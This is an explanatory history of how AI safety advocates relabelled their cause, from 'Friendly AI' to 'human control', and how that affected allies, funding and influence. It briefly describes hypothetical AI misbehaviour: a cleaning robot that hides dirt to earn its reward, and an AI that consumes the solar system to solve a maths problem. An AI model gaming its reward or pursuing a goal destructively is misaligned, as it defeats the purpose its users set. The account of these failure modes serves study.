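# How AI safety advocates' changing labels affected their alliances and influence

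## The labels, the groups behind them and how their effects can be measured

AI safety advocacy is the effort by researchers, charities, donors and campaigners to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. It began around 2000 with a handful of people who spoke of "Friendly AI". Since then advocates have called their cause existential risk, AI safety, AI alignment, AI security, pro-innovation safety and, most recently, human control of AI. They hoped a better name would attract people who had ignored or disliked the old one. It is hard to tell whether it did, because a group that changes its name often changes its demands or budget at the same time, and because AI itself kept changing.

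### Four parties

AI safety advocates worry mainly about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Opponents call them "doomers". Much of the advocates' early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many also hold some version of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority.

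AI ethics researchers study harms from AI already in use, such as a hiring tool that marks down women, and press for fairness, accountability and transparency. Some of them make the distraction argument, which holds that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and money away from present harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, pair this argument with a complaint from the engineering side, that calls for "justice" are too vague to build into a model. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the distraction argument on the grounds that talk of extinction can strengthen the case for regulating AI now, since it widens the range of risks that regulation has to cover.

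The AI companies that matter most here, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They hire from both research communities and do not always lobby for the same policies.

Legislators write the law, with ministers and agencies closely involved. In the United States, both Congress and the state legislatures can regulate AI, but Congress can override state laws (preemption).

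### The names

| Label | What it names | Where the stress falls |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | AI whose goals stay benign towards people | The design of a future, very capable machine |
| Existential risk | Threats to humanity's survival or long-run potential | The size of the stakes; also covers pandemics and nuclear war |
| AI safety | Work against catastrophic harm from advanced AI (narrow) or against any harm from AI (broad) | Depends on the speaker |
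| AI alignment | Getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers or users intend | A technical research problem |
| AI ethics | Research and advocacy on fairness, accountability, transparency and present harms | Justice for people whom AI affects today |
| Responsible AI | An umbrella for developing and using AI safely and ethically | Company and government practice |
| AI security | Protection against hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattack and weapons | Criminals, enemies and national security |
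| Pro-innovation safety | The argument that safety rules are compatible with AI progress or help it | Growth |
| Human control, or "pro-human" AI | The demand that people stay in charge of AI | Jobs, children, concentrated power |

Groups seldom retire an old label when they take up a new one, so the date of a "change of label" is usually a judgement call. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, used the older label "AI safety" in the title of *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, but headed its statement of 5 November 2026 on the US midterm elections "The pro-human movement is winning".

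An organisation can change its name without changing its work. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter published by the UK Parliament (2025), the minister tied the name to risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government said in its press release that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Yet in a written statement to the UK Parliament, the minister maintained that the new name better matched "the priorities they have always focussed on". If he was right, the work did not change, and any measured effect of the renaming comes from the new name and the signal that came with it.

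### Two meanings of "AI safety"

"AI safety" is the most common label and the one that causes the most confusion. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish two ideas that people confuse when they use it. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. This includes work on both biased lending software and AI-assisted bioterrorism. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems, so work on lending software is excluded or marginal.

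Their evidence is that people define AI safety broadly but use the term more narrowly. Wikipedia's entry on AI safety, for instance, opened with accidents, misuse and "other harmful consequences", then described the field as particularly concerned with existential risk. Philosophers call the concept people think they are applying the manifest concept, and the one that actually governs how they use the word the operative concept.

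The choice matters for alliances because a field's boundary helps determine whom politicians treat as its experts. If "AI safety" means only preventing catastrophe, a legislator seeking advice on it won't invite a specialist in discrimination. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that the narrow meaning lets companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. They want the broad meaning, joint conferences, and an end to separate "ethics" and "safety" teams inside AI companies.

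Safety advocates may worry that, under the broad meaning, work on preventing extinction would have to compete with everything else. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that such work would still get priority if it reduced harm better than the alternatives, but they suspect it would not. That is unlikely to reassure anyone who puts a high probability on catastrophe. The broad meaning would not cover all of AI ethics either. By their account, questions about who may legitimately hold power over others, or what justice people are owed after an AI system has harmed them, fall largely outside harm reduction. Their case that the narrow meaning does damage rests on comparing imagined ways of organising the field, not on counts of who sits on expert panels.

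### Frames, and four ways to adjust one

A label is only a name, whereas a frame is the account of a problem that a message gives. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), a review of the sociological research, divides framing into diagnosis (what the problem is and who is to blame), prognosis (what should be done) and motivation (why anyone should join in). "AI security" usually goes with the diagnosis that criminals and hostile states will misuse AI, and "AI alignment" with the diagnosis that the system itself may pursue the wrong goal. The same person can hold both fears and choose which to present first.

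*Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) examines how movements fit their frames to the people they want to recruit. ("Alignment" here is unrelated to AI alignment.) The paper draws on fieldwork with two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements. It names four processes, and AI advocacy has an example of each.

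Bridging links compatible frames that have had no organisational tie. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI combines the two camps' words, "safe" and "ethical", in its name. According to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian body that joined it, the association grew out of a steering committee that the computer scientist Stuart Russell chaired from May 2024. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is an affiliate. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) records a grant of $1.95 million, so part of the association's funding comes from the safety side.

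Amplification emphasizes a value that people already hold. The pro-human campaign's leading principle is that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 83% of Americans polled agreed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026). Agreement that high suggests the belief mostly predated the campaign, as amplification requires.

In frame extension, a movement widens its frame to include issues it thinks potential recruits care about. The Future of Life Institute describes its purpose as steering technology away from "extreme large-scale risks". In March 2026, the institute joined unions, churches and parents' groups in announcing the declaration behind that poll. The declaration's 33 principles also cover chatbots that exploit children's emotional attachment and compulsory labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot. Benford and Snow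 report that extension often starts disputes within a movement over purity and turf. They also cite a hypothesis, from a study of West German protest campaigns, that a frame covering more problems can reach more groups if the problems plausibly connect.

Transformation is the most ambitious of the four, since it replaces an old understanding with a new one. Many people in technology and politics assumed that safety rules slow progress. When the advocacy group Encode promoted SB 53, a 2025 California bill on frontier AI, its press release said that Californians "do not need to choose between AI innovation and safety". The release is evidence that Encode tried to change that assumption, but it can't establish whether anyone's understanding changed.

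The theory describes these moves better than it shows that they work. Benford and Snow found few systematic studies of how framing contributes to a movement's results. The exception they cite is a study of 15 organisations of homeless people in eight US cities, which found a well-developed diagnosis or remedy more consistently than any other condition on the routes to success. They also complain that accounts of contests between rival frames tend to be circular, because they credit a win to the frame's resonance and then treat the win as proof that the frame resonated. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI labels.

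### What counts as influence, and what the records can show

To avoid circular reasoning, the outcome has to be measured separately from the label, and "influence" covers at least five outcomes. Access is a meeting with a minister or an invitation to testify. Media attention is coverage, whether favourable or not. Public support is measured in polls and sometimes in votes. Allies are organisations that will act with a group on a demand, and several acting together form a coalition. Enacted law is a statute in force. A group can have plenty of access but no enacted law, or many allies that the public has never heard of.

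The obvious record of alliances is the signatory list. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) carries the logos of more than 40 organisations, including the campaign group Pause AI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The list shows that each was willing to appear beside the others under one text, but it doesn't show what they contributed afterwards or whether the name "pro-human" affected their decision to sign. Signatories also need to be counted carefully, because Common Cause and Common Cause California appear separately and the press release lists Progressive Democrats of America twice.

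Bill support lists are stronger evidence because they record both support for and opposition to a specific demand. A California State Assembly committee analysis listed civil society groups, unions, AI safety groups and Anthropic as supporters of SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business associations opposed it unless it was amended. The analysts cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after recent amendments. Support lists are also hard to interpret when a bill's text and how advocates promote it change together, because either change may have attracted a new supporter.

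Lobbying filings in the United States disclose who paid whom, roughly how much, and on which issues and bills. Lobbyists do not have to state which side the client took or which member of Congress listened, so the filings are a better guide to effort than to access. Election filings disclose money raised and spent, but with a delay. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates) that reported no donations up to 30 September 2026 and then spent $400,000. They reasoned that it must have raised the money after the cut-off and that voters would not see the donors' names until the next filing.

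Citation networks show which researchers cite each other's work, and co-authorship networks show who writes with whom. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship as the more direct sign of collaboration. In the 6,442 conference papers they studied, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. But they sorted papers into camps partly by keyword, which complicates using their results to study labels, because an author who swapped one term for another could change camps without changing their research.

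Only message experiments can isolate the effect of the words. Researchers randomly assign people to read the same text under different labels, so that, apart from chance, the groups differ only in the label they see. By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026, before and after the talk. A shift in their answers could come from the arguments, the speaker, the discussion or the wish to seem persuaded, and people who go to a talk on AI risk are not typical. Random assignment deals with most of these problems. But these experiments cannot show whether a union will sign a letter six months later.

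News analysis counts articles and codes how they describe an issue. It is the natural way to measure media attention, but a poor measure of what advocates did to earn it. As Benford and Snow point out, activists rarely control which stories the media choose or how the media present their claims.

### Separating the name from everything else

Suppose, to take an invented example, that the Machine Safety League renames itself the Human Control League. Before the change it had 20 allies on its joint letters, and a year later it has 60. The naive effect of the new name is 60 − 20 = 40 allies. Now suppose that similar groups which kept their names went from 20 allies to 50 over the same year. Something gave them 30 more allies without any renaming, and only the League's gain beyond that is a candidate for the effect of its name:

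(60 − 20) − (50 − 20) = 10

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The estimate of 10 is right only if the League would also have gained 30 under its old name, which nobody can observe. If its founder had started appearing on television every week, the League might have gained 40 anyway, and the new name would have had no effect. If the League was not very active and would have gained only 20 under its old name, the new name added 20.

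ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, shows why the assumption is so hard to meet. The subtraction removes a shock that raises every group's numbers equally, but there is little reason to expect that ChatGPT did so. A group with press contacts and a ready warning about powerful AI stood to gain more from the sudden interest than one that published mathematics. Groups also choose when to rename themselves and have reason to do it when the public is newly alarmed, so those that rename may already be growing. Checking whether the two sets of groups grew at similar rates in earlier years helps a little, but with a dozen groups instead of thousands, the evidence will be weak.

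ControlAI, Pause AI and the Alliance for Secure AI are imperfect comparison groups because they kept their own names but also signed the pro-human declaration. If the new label brought in unions and churches, those groups gained allies from it too, and subtracting their gains would understate the label's effect. It is just as easy to overstate the effect, because labels are introduced alongside other efforts. The Future of Life Institute launched its "Protect What's Human" advertising campaign, with a budget of up to $8 million, at about the same time as the declaration.

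Researchers often have no earlier data on legislators' views for comparison. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, the period in which ChatGPT was released. Its authors knew of only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions on AI, which had asked 690 local officials about adopting technology such as self-driving vehicles and autonomous surgery.

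## 2000 to 2018: from Friendly AI to AI safety and alignment

### Friendly AI

On 27 July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young AI theorist with no university post, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. Futurists used "the Singularity" for the moment when self-improving machines would advance beyond human understanding, and the founders wanted to bring it about safely. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute said in its tax filings until 2006 that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". This first label described the technology its users intended to build and only implied their fears about it.

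Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly AI" to mean AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and that benefit people and do not harm them. He expected such systems to become far smarter than their makers, so he ruled out any design that depended on the AI being unintelligent or misinformed. In one of his examples, people ask an AI to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into computing hardware to do so, killing everyone. Anyone who hears this sees at once that it is unfriendly. Yudkowsky hoped to build an AI that understood why people see it that way and so would not need a list of prohibitions.

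Mostly futurists took up Friendly AI. The Singularity Institute announced a draft to "the academic and futurist communities" on a mailing list. The AI developer Ben Goertzel and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler supplied endorsements. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known optimist about the Singularity, ran the website KurzweilAI, which carried a short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001).

Yudkowsky did not want legislators as allies. His table of contents marks regulation with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought this was a basic mistake. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable" and replied that safe AI depended on politics.

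The label was also vague. *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, a post on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate took place, collected the definitions in use. The institute defined a Friendly AI on its website as one whose actions are, on the whole, good for humanity. Elsewhere it was an AI "designed to be of low risk", or one with "a stable, desirable utility function", meaning that it tries to maximise a fixed and acceptable scoring of outcomes. Goertzel used the term for Yudkowsky's particular design, which he thought unachievable. The author worried that people would move from the broad meaning to a narrow one without arguing that the narrow design was the right way to get the broad result. One commenter replied that this was the whole point of the term, since it got people to agree before they knew what they were agreeing to.

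### Existential risk

In March 2002, Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Yale, published a different kind of label, "existential risk". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Bostrom used the term only for dangers that were both global and terminal, and his definition covered all "Earth-originating intelligent life", not only human beings.

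The label "existential risk" covered many dangers besides AI. Bostrom ranked sudden disasters roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction, and he put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. The broad label gave people worried about AI something in common with people worried about nuclear weapons or pandemics. It also did better in universities than "Friendly AI". Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed at Cambridge. But the label specified the scale of a disaster and not its cause, so a machine learning researcher could accept the idea without thinking it called for any work in machine learning.

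"Ethics" was still a shared term in these years, and hardly anyone would have read it as the name of another camp. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* used the word to cover near-term problems, the safety of human-level AI and the moral status of machines.

### How the Singularity Institute became MIRI

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012), a Californian training organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, announced that it had bought the Singularity Institute's brand and web domain, along with its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The institute was to continue under a brand "to be determined", and on 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, date the change to 2012, when the institute agreed to rename itself, but it did not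 take the new name until 2013.

The contract explains why the institute needed a new name, but it chose such a bland one for another reason. According to MIRI (2013), researchers it had asked said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". Some supporters would object that the new name did not describe the work. The institute called this "a feature, not a bug", and pointed to university laboratories with equally general names. Luke Muehlhauser (2013), the executive director, added in *March Newsletter* that the name suited a shift towards technical research. Under him, MIRI was moving away from what it called "movement-building".

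The word "Singularity" had also become a nuisance. In *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a LessWrong thread, a supporter wrote that "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers odd first impressions. According to *The Singularity Wars*, Yudkowsky called what Singularity University did "technoyay". Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel had founded the Summit with the institute, whose other allies up to then included the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Bostrom's group at Oxford. Timelines Wiki dates the field's separation from transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans through technology, to 2013 onward.

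The effect of the institute's new name is hard to isolate because the institute also handed over its conference and training work that winter and concentrated on mathematics. This time a buyer, rather than the institute, set the timing of the name change, which should otherwise have made a before-and-after comparison easier. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits the institute's better standing with donors and AI researchers to Muehlhauser's management, which began in 2011.

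The idea had also reached mainstream computer science under its old name. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google, described Friendly AI before the institute changed its own name, as Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* noted in January 2013. Russell, who became the most important academic ally of the next few years, had therefore already met the argument as "Friendly AI", its oddest label.

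### Puerto Rico and the open letter

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and the physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute the same year. From 2 to 5 January 2015 the institute gathered AI researchers, economists and lawyers in San Juan, Puerto Rico, with no press present, for a meeting titled "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". By 19 January the institute's own web page had the heading "AI safety conference in Puerto Rico", according to a footnote in Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*.

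The organisers of the 2015 Puerto Rico conference chose carefully whom to involve. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific committee of eleven. Five worked for technology companies: Norvig at Google, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, and all three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier. The other six were professors, including Russell and Tegmark. Neither Bostrom nor anyone from MIRI sat on the committee, although Bostrom and Yudkowsky both appeared on the programme. Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre paid for the conference. The guests included Elon Musk, Google's general counsel, Hibbard, and Ilya Sutskever, who would soon help to found OpenAI.

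Old and new labels were both in use at the meeting. One session asked whether "friendly AI" was possible. *The Future of AI* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's booklet of participants' biographies, describes a MIRI researcher as working on "Friendly AI" and Bostrom as known for "existential risk" and "AI safety". The session on law and ethics covered driverless cars, liability, crime, weapons and finance. Its published questions did not mention discrimination, which became the central subject of the AI ethics community that formed over the following years.

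An open letter followed within a week, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" but not for legislation or a slowdown. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice posted by Cambridge's CSER on 11 January, reported more than 70 signatories, including DeepMind's founders, half a dozen other Google staff, Horvitz, Russell, and Tom Dietterich, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society. AAAI's magazine then printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with an editor's note that nearly 7,000 people had signed, including many AAAI Fellows. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter* gives a later total of more than 8,000.

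That is a remarkable list for people who had been posting to futurist mailing lists fourteen years earlier. It is weaker as evidence of a coalition, because AI researchers gave up nothing by signing a call for more AI research.

Musk then paraphrased the letter as a statement about "AI safety". Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him explaining his gift to the Future of Life Institute: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Many of them would probably have agreed, but the letter they had signed used the phrase "robust and beneficial". The letter can't fully explain the gift either, since Musk had spoken at Puerto Rico and was already an adviser to the Cambridge centre.

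Newspapers used neither vocabulary. The Christian Science Monitor's headline *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) is fairly typical of the coverage that careful wording had to compete with. The article quoted a description of the Future of Life Institute as a group working on "existential risks facing humanity". The mood inside the movement was cheerful anyway. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a LessWrong post, looked forward to another year of "AI risk concerns going mainstream".

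The money attracted people who might not have stayed involved because of the letter alone. Most of it went to technical research and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy, as CSER (2015) had said it would. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports 37 projects, including a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control". The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, also contributed. It and Musk funded a £1 million grant to the Oxford and Cambridge existential risk centres, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). The programme therefore supported institutions associated with the older label, although it did not use their vocabulary.

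### *Concrete Problems* and Asilomar

In 2016, six people who built machine learning systems for a living used the phrase "AI safety" in the title of a technical paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's main machine learning laboratory, and John Schulman worked at OpenAI. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Paul Christiano was at Berkeley, and both had attended the Puerto Rico conference.

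"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" focuses on accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of real AI systems. It illustrates five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot may knock over a vase because its objective gives the vase no value (side effects). It may earn its reward by covering dirt so that it can't see it (reward hacking). It can't ask its owner about every object it finds, so it has to learn from rare feedback (scalable oversight). It should try new mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). What it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

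Yudkowsky's solar-system example is reward hacking or a side effect on a very large scale. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges the worry about superintelligence but argues that accidents can be discussed productively without such extreme scenarios. A researcher who thought the extinction argument silly could work on any of the paper's five problems, test the results on existing systems and publish them at an ordinary conference. "Friendly AI" had offered nothing comparable, though this may have had less to do with the name than with the technology, because in 2001 there were no deep learning agents to experiment on.

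In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute followed its Puerto Rico conference with one at Asilomar, California. All three founders of CSER attended (CSER 2017). The participants drafted principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported. These cover privacy, shared prosperity, an arms race in autonomous weapons and, near the end, "catastrophic or existential risks". Under the principle titled "Value Alignment", designers should be able to assure that highly autonomous systems act in line with human values. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed the principles, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sutskever of OpenAI and Yann LeCun of Facebook.

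The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 again mentioned existential risk, and company researchers still signed them. But existential risk was one of 23 items, and none of the items bound the researchers' employers. In 2018 the California legislature endorsed the principles in a resolution that had no legal force.

### Krueger's account

David Krueger, an AI researcher who later became a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, recalls that people worried about existential risk adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. They wanted to make their cause legitimate by broadening it to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. He cites *Concrete Problems* as an example. He thinks the effort partly worked, but that the term then became diluted. Yarin Gal, who held the same post at the institute, used "AI safety" for his own work but not "AI existential safety",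 which, according to Krueger, people had popularised to fight the dilution.

This is a participant's recollection from about a decade later, and he has a stake in it. In 2020 he and Andrew Critch published a research agenda that used the term "existential safety" in its title. Documents from 2015 and 2016 support some of what he remembers.

The meaning of "AI safety" did broaden. The Cambridge centre's notice of January 2015 described the open letter's signatories as "AI scientists and AI safety researchers", and the second group consisted of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. The term there covered only people concerned with existential risk. By June of that year Soares, who had just taken over MIRI from Muehlhauser, was describing its field as "long-term AI safety". He would hardly have needed "long-term" if "AI safety" still referred only to work on existential risk. *Concrete Problems*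 completed the change a year later. But Bostrom's biography shows that the term was already in use by the time of the Puerto Rico meeting, so 2015 looks more like the year the phrase spread than the year it was adopted.

The motive is harder to document. MIRI's market research shows that it chose its name two years earlier to put academics at ease, but no paper from 2015 or 2016 shows anyone deciding to stretch "AI safety" for the same purpose. A simpler explanation for *Concrete Problems* is that four of its authors worked at companies that were building such systems and wanted them to work as intended. Krueger's word "effort" may overstate how coordinated the movement was.

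He also recalls that people divided safety into "short-term" and "long-term" and put research on fairness and accountability in the short-term category with car crashes, even though fairness researchers had almost nothing to do with crashes. The division also implied that existential risk was far off, which Krueger never believed.

### Alignment

While "safety" was widening, some of the same people moved to a narrower word, "alignment". Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, an essay for the online magazine Edge dated 14 November, argued that his field should change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He compared this with nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containment as part of the job. Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter had written about "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper, but few people noticed it.

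Russell paired the phrase with a method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act, assumes that the actions serve some reward function, and works out what that function is. His example in Edge is a robot that watches its owner make coffee. The robot learns how much its owner wants coffee, and so how to be useful, without coming to want coffee itself. At Puerto Rico, on slides headed "Value alignment", Russell admitted that people are irrational and that their values differ. Three months later he explained "provably aligned" AI to a wider public in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). In his slides at Asilomar, Russell (2017) made the case to companies, arguing that even "subintelligent" systems need value alignment to work around people and noting "strong economic incentives".

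In *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, a LessWrong thread about Russell's essay, one commenter compared two ways of pitching MIRI's research to industry. MIRI could present itself as an institute concerned with "the friendliness of AI, in the x-risk sense", or as one that could prove to a trading firm that the firm's self-modifying software would still pursue profit after rewriting itself. The mathematics might be the same in both cases, and the commenter called the idea "just a branding suggestion". Another commenter was struck that Russell, a respected professor, had arrived at a view so close to MIRI's, until others pointed to his textbook.

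The word "alignment" then spread through a small circle. Rob Bensinger of MIRI picked it up from Russell, and Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015. Christiano was using it by 2016, although he still preferred "AI control" for the problem of keeping systems from competently pursuing the wrong thing. Sometime in the next two years he renamed his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment". Rohin Shah, then at Berkeley, started his *Alignment Newsletter* in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, took its name in July. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers also adopted the word. Russell later moved to "provably beneficial AI", and the subtitle of his 2019 book includes the phrase "the problem of control".

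Some people at the time preferred "alignment" because "AI safety" had come to cover so many other security and ethical concerns. Others objected that the two terms mean different things. An AI in a sealed box might be safe without being aligned, and an aligned AI might still do terrible damage through carelessness or incompetence. James Miller, an economist who taught the subject to undergraduates at Smith College, kept using "AI safety" because outsiders understood it.

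### Names that lost

Around 2017 an effective altruist proposed the term "AI accidents" as a compromise. He or she argued that advocates were using "AI risk" to mean the risk of one particular catastrophe, so sceptics who rejected that catastrophe seemed to reject "AI risk" altogether, even though they worried about smaller failures. The proposal put all these failures on one scale, with a car crash or a racist sentencing algorithm near the bottom, the 2010 "flash crash" on the US stock market further up, and a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal at the top. People could then disagree about how far up the scale to worry, and an official could bring up the superintelligence case in a meeting without seeming to talk about science fiction.

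The "accident" label was the most explicit attempt among the proposed names to share a category with people who studied biased algorithms. Readers pointed out that researchers might endorse "preventing accidents" with driverless cars in mind, and advocates would then count them as supporters of work on superintelligence. "You'll get fewer funny looks," one wrote, "but only by conflating and muddling the issues." Another recalled how chemists had relabelled their work as nanotechnology when there was money in it, and expected computer science departments to do the same with safety. A third complained that "accident" gives no idea of scale. The name did not catch on, though *Concrete Problems* had already made much of the same idea part of "AI safety".

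Soares later criticized the term "AI safety", which he had used to introduce MIRI in 2015. People heard it as a demand for AI that is harmless and useless, or as a refusal to take any risk. His own standard for calling a human-level AI "safe" was low, no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, because he thought anyone who got that far could easily get much further. His ultimate goal was an excellent long-run future that included superintelligence. He wrote that advocates should drop the label if it led people to mistake a proxy for that goal.

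Soares's critics thought he had misjudged the audience. One replied that every AI developer already wants good outcomes, so a label promising them would change nobody's work, whereas "safety" at least starts from systems that cause unintended harm. Soares's argument was logically stronger, since a permanent halt to AI would be perfectly safe but would fail to achieve his goal. As advice about public language, the reply seems stronger to me only if the aim is to recruit strangers, which was never quite Soares's aim.

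### What the broader label bought

Money is a better test of commitment than signatures.

| When | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2012–13 | Supporters' fundraiser | MIRI | $230,000 |
| January 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute, for research grants | $10 million |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Over $5.5 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million |
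| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million |

The first figure comes from Muehlhauser's newsletter, the figure for Russell's centre from the Future of Life Institute, and the two 2017 figures from Timelines Wiki. The people who had invented "Friendly AI" received more money than before, but OpenAI's grant was eight times the size of theirs. Most of the new money went to universities and to a laboratory that was trying to build advanced AI. From then on, the safety community had allies inside the AI companies, and a good part of the community worked for those companies.

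Burden et al. attribute the growth in research and funding to the deep learning boom that began in 2012 and to the attention that *Superintelligence* received. Bill Gates and Musk praised that book even though it discussed superintelligence openly instead of focusing on less contentious subjects such as driverless cars. Some of the companies' interest also predated the new vocabulary. Norvig had co-written the textbook, and Shane Legg of DeepMind had written his doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligence. The change of label probably mattered less to people like them than to the thousands who signed after them, who could support "robust and beneficial" AI without taking a view on extinction. The new label did not win over everyone in the industry. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was publicly dismissive in 2017, the same year his chief AI scientist signed the Asilomar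 Principles.

The drawback was that people could no longer tell what an "AI safety researcher" believed. One might work on robot vacuum cleaners and another on existential risk, and a count of safety papers or safety staff would include both. "Alignment" was supposed to fix this, and in his 2021 doctoral thesis Krueger described it as the more popular term and the one more specific to existential risk. But its meaning shifted too. A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and Krueger thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

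## 2018 to 2022: AI ethics, responsible AI and a divided research field

By 2018 AI safety had donors and allies inside the AI companies, while anyone working on AI might still use the word "ethics". That changed once researchers who studied bias and accountability had their own conferences. Over the next four years "AI ethics" came to mean a community as well as a subject, and many of its members began to see AI safety as a rival.

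### New conferences and "responsible AI"

The annual conferences on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) both began in 2018. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) counted 1,775 papers in the two conferences' proceedings. One of the best known, *Gender Shades*, was presented at the first FAccT. In it, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

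In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) credit well-publicised cases of discrimination and surveillance with several early shifts in AI policy. Their examples include the backlash against an algorithm that sorted British visa applications, a law on AI in job interviews, and a Californian law that requires bots to identify themselves. Legislators could understand such harms without any theory of superintelligence, and AI safety advocates had no comparable scandals to point to in these years.

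Companies responded with principles. Google published a set in June 2018, after employees protested against its work for the Pentagon, and Microsoft opened an Office of Responsible AI in 2019. The term "responsible AI" suited companies because it described their conduct without specifying what they would be responsible for. Stix and Maas cite "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" as an example of a principle too vague to produce a policy. They also report the criticism that the many codes of AI ethics agree only on the surface.

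### Google's dismissals

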